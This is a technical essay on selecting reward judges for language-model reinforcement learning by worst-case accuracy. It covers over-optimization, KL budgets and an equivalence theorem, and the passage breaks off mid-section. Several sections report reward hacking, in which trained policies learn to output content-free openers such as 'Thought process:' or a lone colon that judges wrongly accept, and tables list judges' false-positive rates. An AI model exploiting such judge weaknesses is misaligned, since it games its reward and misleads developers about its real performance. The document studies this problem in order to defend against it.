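# Choosing a training reward by its worst-case accuracy on responses the policy can reach

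## How a judge becomes a training reward and how its accuracy is usually measured

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several responses to a prompt, a scorer gives each one a grade, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to produce more responses like those that scored well. Training produces too many responses for people to grade by hand. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), each training run produced more than 300,000 responses, even though the models had only one to two billion parameters, tiny by current standards. Developers therefore use an automatic scorer, called a *judge*, to supply the reward.

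Developers usually choose among judges by *average accuracy*, the share of held-out examples (examples not used to build the judge) on which the judge agrees with a trusted verdict. But training moves the model towards whatever the judge scores highly, including responses it scores highly by mistake. The alternative is to choose by *worst-case accuracy*, the judge's lowest accuracy over the responses, or kinds of response, that the model could realistically come to produce.

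### The training loop and its judges

For any prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. The *policy* is this probability distribution for the model in training, and the *base policy* is the distribution before training. At each step, the algorithm picks some prompts, samples a group of responses to each from the current policy, and sends them to the judge for scoring. It then changes the model's parameters to make responses with above-average scores more probable and the others less probable. The next step samples from the changed policy. The judge is the only part of this loop that might check responses against the truth.

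Judges come in three main kinds. A *learned reward model* is a language model with an extra output that produces a single number. Its developers train it on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the Bradley–Terry model as the canonical formulation. In this model, a response with score $r_1$ beats one with score $r_2$ with probability $e^{r_1}/(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})$. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a response that leads by one point has a 73% chance. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score of 2.4 has no meaning by itself.

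A *language model asked to grade* needs no special training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which each prompt comes with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets.

A *trained answer verifier* gives a verdict of right or wrong. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) built one for software repair in *SWE-RM*. It reads the full record of a coding agent's attempt and outputs YES or NO. The reward is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. They labelled the training attempts by running tests on the repaired code.

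Each kind of judge approximates a more trusted verdict, the *gold label*, which may come from a person, an exact checker such as a test suite, or a stronger model that costs too much to run on every training response. Yang and colleagues' gold judge cost twenty times as much as the judge they trained on. Gold labels can also be wrong. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes the verifier that supplies the reward, the "golden" verifier that checks it, and an oracle that nobody can consult; agreement between the first two does not establish that either is correct. Wang and colleagues defined quality as the average of two large reward models, which preferred the same response in 91.4% of a set of calibration pairs. When the gold standard is that imprecise, a gap of a point or two between judges means little.

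### What the accuracy figures measure

Reward models are usually judged by *ranking accuracy*, the percentage of pairs in which the model scores the chosen response above the rejected one. *RewardBench* (2024), a widely used test set, measures accuracy this way, and random guessing would score 50%. Malik and colleagues made the test harder by asking for the one right response among four, which lowers the score for random guessing to 25%. In mid-2025 the best reward model scored 84.1% on their benchmark, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model prompted to grade, scored 79.5%.

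A judge that gives single verdicts can go wrong in two ways. The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong responses that it accepts, and the *false-negative rate* is the share of right responses that it rejects. Average accuracy blends the two. Suppose that 100 held-out responses contain 40 right ones and 60 wrong ones, and that two judges grade them all:

| | Right responses accepted | Wrong responses accepted | Accuracy | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
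|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 36 of 40 | 9 of 60 | 87% | 10% | 15% |
| Judge B | 30 of 40 | 3 of 60 | 87% | 25% | 5% |

The judges are equally accurate, but one in five of the responses that A rewards is wrong, compared with one in eleven for B. This equality also depends on the share of responses that are right. On harder prompts, where only 10% are right, the same error rates give A an accuracy of 85.5% and B 93%, and 60% of the responses A rewards are wrong.

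Real judges differ at least this much. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a test on 500 competition mathematics problems in which a rule-based answer checker had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, while a language-model verifier had 33.6% and 16.2%. Model-based verifiers mostly lean towards accepting responses, though the survey lists one that accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses and rejected 39.2% of right ones.

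A judge's false-positive and false-negative rates depend on the score threshold for accepting a response. *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids the need to choose one. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn right response scores higher than a randomly drawn wrong one. For example, suppose three right responses score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four wrong ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The judge orders eleven of the twelve right–wrong pairs correctly, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

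Researchers often compute AUC separately for each prompt and report the average, as in *RLPR* (2025), which used gold labels from human annotators. The average can hide low AUCs on some prompts. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) compared a reward model's scores with a verifier's verdicts on the responses from one step of a training run. The median AUC was 0.92, but the mean was 0.79 because roughly a fifth of the groups had an AUC of 0.7 or lower.

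Shum and colleagues found a practical reason to look at AUC when they compared two verifiers that were almost equally good at picking the best of many attempts. Using them for selection raised a coding agent's success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points. When they were used as training rewards, one supported steady improvement, but training with the other became unstable and collapsed. The verifier whose training collapsed had an AUC 0.095 lower and was about three times worse calibrated, meaning that its scores matched the real chance of success less well. This comparison of one pair of early, small verifiers shows that selection scores can miss something important, but not which of the two differences caused the collapse.

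### From scores to a changed policy

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) describes as the workhorse for training models to reason. GRPO turns the judge's scores into an *advantage* for each response by comparing it with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the judge's score for response $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the average score in the group, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores.

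If the judge accepts two responses in a group of eight (reward 1) and rejects six (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each accepted response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one gets −0.58. The algorithm makes the accepted responses more probable and the rejected ones less probable, in proportion to these advantages, and limits how far the probabilities can move in one update.

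Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gives a closed form for the advantage when rewards are right-or-wrong. If the judge accepts a share $p$ of the group, accepted responses get $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and rejected ones get $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, so an accepted response gets more weight when fewer are accepted. If the judge accepts only one response out of eight, that response gets +2.65, the largest value possible in a group of this size. On a hard prompt, where perhaps none of the eight is right, a single false positive gets this same advantage. If the judge gives all eight the same verdict, the policy learns nothing from the group.

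Over many steps these pushes carry the policy away from where it started. The standard measure of that distance is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) from the base policy $\pi_0$ to the trained policy $\pi$:

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the *nat*. If a kind of response made up 1% of the base policy's output and makes up 50% of the trained policy's, with nothing else changed, the divergence is $0.5\log 50 + 0.5\log(0.5/0.99)$, about 1.6 nats. Many training recipes subtract a penalty, β times this divergence, from the reward $r$. The optimal policy under this penalty multiplies the base probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, so with β = 0.25 an undeserved extra point from the judge makes a response about 55 times more probable relative to other responses.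 Many GRPO implementations set β to zero, which leaves the divergence without an explicit limit.

*Best-of-n* applies the same kind of pressure without changing the model. It draws $n$ responses from the base policy and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. Let $u$ be the share of base-policy responses that a given response outscores. For a single draw, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ draws, $u$ has density $nu^{n-1}$, which is concentrated near 1. With $n = 256$, the selected response is in the judge's top 1% of base-policy responses 92% of the time. The KL divergence of the best-of-$n$ density from the uniform one is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 4.5 nats for $n = 256$.

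This formula is an upper bound on the divergence of best-of-n, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024). Researchers had used it as the exact value for several years. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n can at most always choose the better output, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is close when each response is very improbable and $n$ is not too large, which is often true of long texts.

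### Over-optimization

Researchers had often seen a policy's real quality fall while its reward kept rising, but measuring this carefully would have required a very large number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, with 10% set aside for testing, and trained much smaller judges, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Then they optimized policies against the judges, both with best-of-n and with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm on which GRPO builds. Because the gold model could score any response, they could plot the gold score at every distance from the base policy.

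The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the judge's score kept climbing. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ for best-of-$n$ and $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ for reinforcement learning, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ is not the penalty above). The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. With invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score would peak at 4 nats and return to its starting level at 16. The team fitted the best-of-$n$ form on $n$ up to 1,000, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000, about 10 nats.

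Larger judges had a smaller β, so quality began to fall later. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, as policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached peak quality at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same result, so the same KL divergence does not represent the same amount of optimization under both methods.

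Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in quality mainly to optimization producing responses unlike any in the judge's training data, where the link between the judge's score and the gold score weakens. For example, a judge that has only seen cases where longer answers are better will keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They also considered a judge whose score is the gold score plus independent noise. If the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, selecting hard on the judge's score gives, on average, half the gain that score shows, but quality never falls.

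An imperfect judge does not always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a judge that adds the same constant to every true score. It still ranks responses perfectly despite the wrong scores, so selecting responses by its scores does no harm.

The same pattern appears with newer models and judges. Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold standard. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. A constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rose. Wang and colleagues saw a milder version using judges with about 80% ranking accuracy and a KL penalty. In their runs, 41% to 66% of the judge's score gain had no matching gain in gold score,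 but the gold score levelled off and hardly fell, which they attribute to the penalty.

### Fixed examples, moving responses

Every accuracy figure above depends on the set of responses used to measure it, and nearly all of those sets were collected before training began. Suppose the base policy writes a certain kind of wrong response one time in a thousand, and the judge gives it the highest score. In a held-out set of 1,000 responses, this lowers the judge's accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points. Under best-of-256 sampling, the judge selects that kind of response 23% of the time.

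Gupta and Joshi raise the same concern about almost all the error rates in their survey. In one study they cite, the share of wrong responses that a verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the responses got stronger, though that study did not train a policy against the verifier. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did train policies against its judges. Before training, a weak judge agreed with the majority vote of a panel of reference models on 76% to 82% of verdicts, and a strong judge agreed on 92%. The experimenters then checked the rubric criteria that each judge newly credited during training. With the weak judge on medical prompts, the share of these credits that were wrong grew from 39% to 65%. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

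Average accuracy did identify the better judge here, but it did not show that only one judge's errors would multiply during training. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* that judges of similar accuracy can lead to policies of quite different quality. The DeepSeekMath team expected an old reward model to become inadequate as the policy changed, and experimented with retraining it between rounds on fresh samples from the policy. A developer choosing a judge before training has no such samples and must use the base policy to predict which responses the judge will later grade.

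## What "worst case" and "reachable" can mean

A judge's worst-case accuracy depends on the set of responses considered. Almost all judges get the same score if the set includes every possible string, and the criterion is close to average accuracy if it includes only the base policy's usual responses. The useful definitions fall between these extremes and differ in how they determine which responses training could reach.

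Worst-case accuracy comes from adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs designed to fool a classifier. An image classifier's *robust accuracy* is the share of test images that it labels correctly whatever small change an attacker makes, such as shifting each pixel by a few brightness levels. Limiting attacks to small changes works poorly for text, because changing one digit can make a right answer wrong, and a policy may learn to write a lone colon, which is nothing like a real solution. For judges, the limit is what a policy would write. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) applies this limit using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. The strings it tests have perplexities below about 100, whereas gradient-based attacks find strings with perplexities of a million or more, which no policy would write.

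### Why the worst case needs a limit

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave twelve judges questions with reference answers, but replaced the response with one of ten strings that contain no answer, such as a blank space, a colon, "Solution" or "Thought process:". Every acceptance is therefore a false positive. The table shows each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, an ordinary test of answer checking, and its false-positive rates over five question sets. The last column gives the rate for the worst string on the worst question set.

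| Judge | Ordinary accuracy | Average false-positive rate | Worst false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-32B | 95.2% | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Multi-sub RM | 95.0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Master-RM-7B | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
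| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Omni-Judge | 80.2% | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 80.0% | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| General-Verifier | 67.7% | 9.7% | 87.0% |

The top seven judges differ by at most 1.6 points in ordinary accuracy, but their worst false-positive rates range from 2.9% to 90.9%. The two Master-RM judges did best partly because Zhao's team fine-tuned them to avoid such false positives, using the opening sentences of solutions, labelled as wrong.

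Even so, every judge accepted at least one string on at least one question. Over all strings and questions, each has a worst-case accuracy of zero, so Master-RM-7B ties with LLaMA3-70B. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, found the same weakness in newer judges when they tested 14 nonsensical or manipulative strings. Qwen3.6-35B, released in 2026, accepted a lone "{" on 84.7% of problems. Qwen3.8-27B, from the same year, did far better but still accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5%.

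Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved a similar result about whole policies in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call an imperfect reward *hackable* if changing the policy can raise its average value while lowering the average true reward. A non-constant reward is unhackable over all policies only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does.

Suppose that, for a single prompt, the two rewards agree on the best and the worst policy. Mixtures of these two policies cover every level of reward in between, so any third policy equals one mixture on the imperfect reward and one on the true reward. If these two mixtures differ, the mixture halfway between them beats the third policy on one reward and loses to it on the other.

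The conclusion changes for a finite list of policies. According to the corrected theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), some non-constant reward is unhackable without ranking the listed policies exactly as the true reward does, unless those policies are all mixtures along a single line. A KL budget does not avoid the impossibility result, because it admits every policy sufficiently close to the base policy, and the result covers any set containing such a neighbourhood. However small the budget, any judge that ranks policies differently from the gold label is hackable in this strict sense. A criterion for choosing judges therefore has to measure how much goes wrong within a given limit. Skalse and colleagues called their definition arguably too strict and suggested weighting failures by the chance that training encounters them.

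### Five definitions

The exact definition matters. Wen and colleagues found that the way researchers measure a judge's accuracy changes how well that accuracy predicts the trained policy's quality. Below, $D$ is the set of prompts, $\pi_0$ the base policy, $J(x,y)$ the judge's verdict on response $y$ to prompt $x$ (1 for accept, 0 for reject), $G(x,y)$ the gold label and $r(x,y)$ the judge's score.

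**Probability floor.** The judge passes at floor $\tau$ if $J(x,y)=G(x,y)$ for every prompt in $D$ and every response with $\pi_0(y\mid x)\ge\tau$. For pairs, it must score the better response higher whenever both responses have probability at least $\tau$. The developer fixes the base policy, the prompts and $\tau$. For a graded score, one can instead report the probability of the judge's most probable error, where lower is better.

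*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives theoretical support for a floor. In a simplified model of training, with one prompt and exact gradients, a policy trained on the judge's reward stays close to one trained on the true reward if the two rewards differ only on responses whose total probability is small enough at the start. The permitted probability shrinks exponentially with training time, so a longer run needs a lower floor.

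Unlike the theorem, however, a floor on individual responses does not limit the total probability of the errors. If each of a response's 500 tokens (word pieces) has probability 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about $10^{-23}$. Any practical floor would therefore exclude nearly all long responses, although together they may make up most of the policy's output. It makes more sense to apply the floor to kinds of response.

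**KL budget.** The second definition takes the lowest accuracy over all policies within $\kappa$ nats of the base policy:

$$W_\kappa(J)=\min_{\pi:\ \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\le\kappa}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\ y\sim\pi}\big[\mathbb{1}\{J(x,y)=G(x,y)\}\big]$$

The developer fixes the base policy, the prompts, $\kappa$, and whether the limit applies to each prompt or to the average over prompts. An average limit lets the worst policy use most of its budget on the prompts where the judge is weakest.

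On a single prompt, the worst policy moves probability from responses the judge gets right to those it gets wrong. A judge that is wrong on 1% of the base policy's responses falls to 50% accuracy at 1.6 nats and to zero at $\log(1/0.01)$, or 4.6 nats. These figures depend only on the judge's average error rate, which leads to the equivalence theorem in the next section.

The definition is pessimistic because the worst policy may put more probability on correct responses that the judge rejects, although training would push the policy away from them. For pairs, both responses come independently from $\pi$. The average error rate then no longer determines the worst case, because the same number of misordered pairs can come from one overrated response or from a class of responses ranked in reverse.

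**Best-of-n.** The score is the share of the judge's best-of-$n$ picks that are right:

$$B_n(J)=\mathbb{E}\big[G(x,\hat y)\big],\qquad \hat y=\arg\max_{y_1,\dots,y_n\sim\pi_0} r(x,y_i)$$

The developer fixes the base policy, the prompts, $n$ and a rule for ties, but doesn't need a training algorithm. If the judge gives only verdicts and ties are broken at random, the score for large $n$ is the share of accepted responses that are correct. For Judges A and B in the previous section, that is 80% and 91%, and increasing $n$ further doesn't change it. A judge with finer scores can keep getting worse as $n$ grows.

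For pairs, the test is whether the judge's pick is better, according to the gold label, than a fresh response from the base policy. Ranking accuracy with one correct response among four is similar to best-of-4, except that the candidates come from a fixed dataset.

**Listed categories.** The developer lists kinds of response and takes the judge's lowest accuracy on any of them:

$$C(J)=\min_{c}\ \text{accuracy of } J \text{ on category } c$$

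When accuracy is measured on pairs, a category's accuracy is the share of pairs in which a right response outscores a wrong one from that category. The developer must specify the prompts, the list of categories and the examples that represent each category. The base policy matters only if it supplies the examples. The worst false-positive rates in the table above are of this type, with each combination of string and question set treated as a category.

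The choice of examples within a family can matter as much as the list of families. Lyu and colleagues grouped hacking responses into 14 families and found that a judge's false-positive rate on a single string could differ from the average for that string's family by up to 67 points.

**Trained policy.** The most direct definition trains a policy $\pi_J$ against the judge and measures the judge's accuracy on the result:

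$$T(J)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\ y\sim\pi_J}\big[\mathbb{1}\{J(x,y)=G(x,y)\}\big]$$

A pair can consist of one response from the trained policy and one from the base policy. The developer fixes the base policy, the prompts, the algorithm and its settings, and the length of the run. For example, Lyu and colleagues ran GRPO for 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt, for a total of 76,800 responses.

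A judge's accuracy on the responses a policy reaches can be far below its benchmark accuracy. Zhao and colleagues found their empty strings after a 7-billion-parameter policy collapsed during training with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. On 5,000 further questions, 94% of the policy's outputs were "Thought Process:" and nearly all the rest were similar openers. The judge accepted about 90% of the outputs, so its accuracy on them was about 10%, compared with 94.3% on VerifyBench.

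Results also vary between runs. In Li and colleagues' experiments with one judge on competition mathematics, five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed, so the developer must decide how many runs to do and whether to use the average or the minimum of their results. Training a policy against every candidate reward also uses the compute that a selection criterion is supposed to save.

### How the definitions can disagree

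Suppose that on some prompt the base policy writes correct solutions 60% of the time, wrong solutions 39.9% of the time and a bare opener 0.1% of the time. Judge P's only mistake is to score the opener one point above correct solutions. Judge Q's only mistake is to accept a kind of wrong solution that makes up 2% of the output, which it scores one point below correct solutions. Both judges score everything they reject much lower. The trained policy in the table is the ideal result of training with a KL penalty of β = 0.1.

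| Criterion | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 99.9% | 98% |
| Probability floor of 1%, applied to kinds | pass | fail |
| KL budget of 1.6 nats | 68% | 42% |
| Best-of-256 | 77% | 100% |
| Listed categories (right, wrong, opener) | 0% | 95% |
| Trained policy | 3% | 100% |

P does better under the floor and the KL budget because they depend only on how probable each error is under the base policy. Best-of-n and training also depend on the score each error receives, and P's rare mistake is worse by that measure. The category definition doesn't depend on probability, so P would do just as badly under it even if the policy never wrote the opener.

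### Choosing the budget

With a KL budget of zero, the KL definition gives average accuracy on the base policy's responses. With $n=1$, best-of-n gives every judge the same score, because there is only one response to choose from. Budgets can also be too large. On a single prompt, a judge with error rate $e$ scores zero once the KL budget reaches $\log(1/e)$, so at a budget of 4.6 nats, a judge that errs 1% of the time and one that errs 5% of the time both score zero. The budget matters for training too. In the example, raising the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.25 keeps the policy closer to its starting point and raises Judge P's accuracy on the trained policy from 3% to 92%.

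A starting point for the reachability threshold is $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of responses the planned training run will produce. A kind of response with probability below about $1/N$ will probably not appear unless training first makes it more common. For a run of 76,800 responses, $1/N$ is about 0.0013%.

This is a cautious limit, because a response that appears once is rarely enough for the policy to learn a hack. In Lyu and colleagues' sample of 174,760 responses from a small base policy, only 19 belonged to the 14 hacking families. When they trained this policy against a judge known to be vulnerable, it produced five such responses in 76,800 and never learned to exploit the judge. Learning a hack depends on how often a response both appears and earns a reward, which a later section measures as exposure.

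A budget in nats is harder to match to a planned run. Because reinforcement learning uses more KL divergence than best-of-n, a $\kappa$ taken from a best-of-n experiment may exclude policies that training will reach.

### A score for a judge and a policy together

Except for listed categories with fixed examples, all these definitions depend on the base policy, so a judge's score can change when the policy does. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, graded several models' mathematics answers with the same rule-based verifier. On average, it recognized 92% of the correct answers from two models trained for long reasoning, and a clearly higher share from weaker models. The stronger models solved harder questions whose answers the verifier's rules did not cover.

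The same dependence appears in training. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned a model into three starting policies that produced the hacking strings at different rates. They then trained all three on hard problems against the same judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Only one policy learned to exploit the judge.

Shang and colleagues' *harm-aware accuracy* is a variant of ranking accuracy that doesn't count a misranked pair as an error if the judge scores the worse response below the average for the policy's own responses, since training tends to make such responses less probable. The same judge can therefore have different harm-aware accuracies on the same pairs, depending on which policy will be trained on its scores.

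Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a judge's error rates on the policy's own outputs at both the start and the end of training. A developer who switches to a new base policy has to repeat the measurement at the start of training for every candidate judge.

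## When worst-case and average accuracy give the same ranking

In its simplest form, the KL budget is redundant, because worst-case accuracy ranks judges in the same order as average accuracy when verdicts are either right or wrong and the search can reweight examples freely. The KL budget looks like the most demanding of the five definitions because it tests the judge on the policy where it errs most, out of all policies near the base policy.

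### The equivalence theorem

*Distributionally robust* learning trains or tests a classifier on the least favourable distribution near the one that produced its data. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that for classification this often gives the same result as using the original distribution. A judge is also a classifier, whose examples are prompt–response pairs and whose correct labels are the gold labels.

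The theorem covers a whole family of distance measures, the *f-divergences*. For a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, the divergence of a distribution $Q$ from the original distribution $P$ is

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[f\!\left(\frac{Q}{P}\right)\right]$$

and $f(t)=t\ln t$ gives the KL divergence. Let $p$ be a judge's average error on examples from $P$, and let $q$ be its highest average error over all distributions $Q$ with $D_f(Q\,\|\,P)\le\kappa$. For two judges 1 and 2, if $q_1<1$, then

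$$q_1<q_2 \iff p_1<p_2$$

If $q_1=1$, every judge whose average error is at least as high as $p_1$ also has a worst-case error of 1.

The proof treats $Q$ as a reweighting of $P$ in which each example gets a nonnegative weight $Q/P$ and the weights average 1. In any worst-case weighting, we can replace the weights on the judge's errors with their average, and do the same for the weights on its correct verdicts. This leaves the judge's error unchanged, because every error counts the same, and cannot raise the divergence, because $f$ is convex. So two numbers describe the worst case, one weight for all errors and one for all correct verdicts. Their worst-case values depend on the judge only through $p$, not on which responses it gets wrong.

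We still need to show that a larger $p$ gives a larger $q$. Suppose judge 1 has worst-case error $q_1$ and judge 2 has a higher average error, $p_2>p_1$. If $p_2 \ge q_1$, judge 2's worst-case error is higher than $q_1$. Otherwise, raising judge 2's error to $q_1$ means multiplying the probability of its errors by $q_1/p_2$, which is smaller than the factor $q_1/p_1$ for judge 1. This uses less divergence, so the remaining budget allows judge 2's error to rise above $q_1$.

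The same argument applies to a finite held-out set. Reweighting 1,000 labelled responses in the least favourable way gives no information beyond the number of errors. Hu and colleagues concluded that tuning a classifier's settings by this criterion selects the settings with the lowest average error.

Training a judge this way does not obviously help either. In experiments with linear classifiers, robust training with an unrestricted $Q$ gave a higher average error than ordinary training on all eight datasets. Hu and colleagues suspect that robust training was too sensitive to outliers, since in many cases it amounts to ordinary training with a loss that penalizes large errors more steeply.

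### The KL case in numbers

For the KL divergence the worst case has a simple equation. Raising the total probability of the judge's errors from $p$ to $q$ multiplies the probability of each error by $q/p$ and that of each correct verdict by $(1-q)/(1-p)$. The cost in KL divergence is

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}=\kappa$$

The left side grows as $q$ rises above $p$, so the worst-case error is the value of $q$ at which the left side equals the budget. At $q=1$ the second term is zero and the first is $\ln(1/p)$, which the previous section identified as the budget at which the judge's accuracy falls to zero.

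| Average error | Worst case at 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 2 nats | 3 nats | 5 nats | Budget at which it reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 36% | 58% | 77% | 100% | 4.6 nats |
| 2% | 11% | 43% | 67% | 87% | 100% | 3.9 nats |
| 5% | 17% | 56% | 82% | 100% | 100% | 3.0 nats |
| 10% | 26% | 69% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 2.3 nats |
| 20% | 40% | 86% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.6 nats |

Every column ranks the judges in the same order as the first, apart from the ties at 100%. The worst case does stretch the scale, so at 1 nat the three-point gap between judges with 2% and 5% average error becomes 13 points. The wider gap adds no information, because the worst-case error is a fixed function of the average error.

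In most real training runs, the KL divergence is large enough that judges tie at a worst-case error of 100%. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), it had reached 5.0–7.3 nats in one setting and 13.5–15.8 in another by the time the policy began to exploit the judge. At 5 nats, every judge with an average error above 0.67% has a worst-case error of 100%. At 13.5 nats, an average of one error in 730,000 responses is enough to produce the same result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 3 to 10 nats as a rule of thumb for a healthy range during training, and even at 3 nats, all judges with an average error of 5% or more tie. Best-of-256 reaches about 4.5 nats, where all judges with an average error above 1.1% tie.

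These divergences overstate how far a run moves towards the judge's errors. Gao and colleagues pointed out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL divergence without affecting any score. A well-targeted change can also alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. A developer could therefore argue for a $\kappa$ well below the measured value. But if the developer lowers $\kappa$ until the judges stop tying, worst-case accuracy ranks them in the same order as average accuracy.

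### Prompts that the policy cannot choose

The theorem lets $Q$ move probability from any example to any other. A policy can move probability only among responses to the same prompt, because the developer supplies the prompts. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) shows this in the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, which normalizes the response probabilities separately for each prompt. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) searches for the worst policy within a limit on the average KL divergence. One multiplier enforces that limit across all prompts, but each prompt again has its own normalization.

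Write $p_x$ for the judge's error rate on the base policy's responses to prompt $x$, and $g_\kappa(p)$ for the solution $q$ of the equation above, or 1 if the budget is at least $\ln(1/p)$. With a budget of $\kappa$ nats for each prompt, the worst-case error is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[g_\kappa(p_x)\big]$$

The theorem still holds on any single prompt, but not for the average over prompts. For example, one judge might err on 5% of the responses to every prompt, while another errs on every response to 10% of prompts and never on the rest.

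| | Average error | Worst case at 1 nat, if $Q$ could also change the prompts | Worst case at 1 nat per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors spread evenly | 5% | 56% | 56% |
| Errors concentrated on some prompts | 10% | 69% | 10% |

The first judge has higher average accuracy than the second (95% against 90%) but much lower worst-case accuracy (44% against 90%). On each prompt, the policy can shift towards the 5% of responses that the first judge gets wrong. It can't raise the second judge's error rate this way, because that judge gets every response right on its good prompts and every response wrong on its bad ones. The second judge's worst-case accuracy therefore stays at 90% however large the budget is, and it exceeds the first judge's once the budget passes about 0.02 nats.

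The two figures stay the same if the limit applies to the average KL divergence across prompts instead of to each prompt separately. For the judge with evenly spread errors, all prompts are alike, and each extra nat of divergence on a prompt raises the error there by less than the one before, so the worst policy divides the divergence equally among prompts.

The example is an extreme case of a general rule. The function $g_\kappa$ is concave, so an extra point of average error adds more to the worst case when the error is low than when it is high. Among judges with the same average error $p$, the worst-case error is therefore highest, at $g_\kappa(p)$, when the errors are spread evenly over prompts. It is lowest, at $p$, when the judge is either entirely right or entirely wrong on each prompt. For an average error of 5% and a budget of 1 nat per prompt, the worst-case error can be anywhere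 from 5% to 56%. Neither average accuracy nor a worst case computed on examples pooled from all prompts shows this difference.

Even so, a developer should not necessarily want the concentrated judge. If it accepts every wrong answer to a prompt and rejects every right one, training will teach the policy to answer that prompt wrongly. Although the judge's accuracy there cannot fall below zero, the policy's quality can fall far below where it started. The calculation also treats prompts as separate, whereas a real policy uses the same parameters for all of them, so a habit learned on the bad prompts can spread to others. *Wrong the Same Way* studies how this sharing can both suppress and amplify reward hacking. The worst policy is also defined without using the judge's own scores, which steer real training.

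### Categories and graded errors

Hu and colleagues blamed the equivalence partly on the excessive freedom of $Q$, and proposed restricting it. The developer sorts examples into categories in advance. The worst-case distribution may then change how common each category is, but not the mix of examples inside it. Their formula for the resulting worst-case error uses the Pearson divergence, for which $f(t)=(t-1)^2$, and holds when the budget $\delta$ is not too large:

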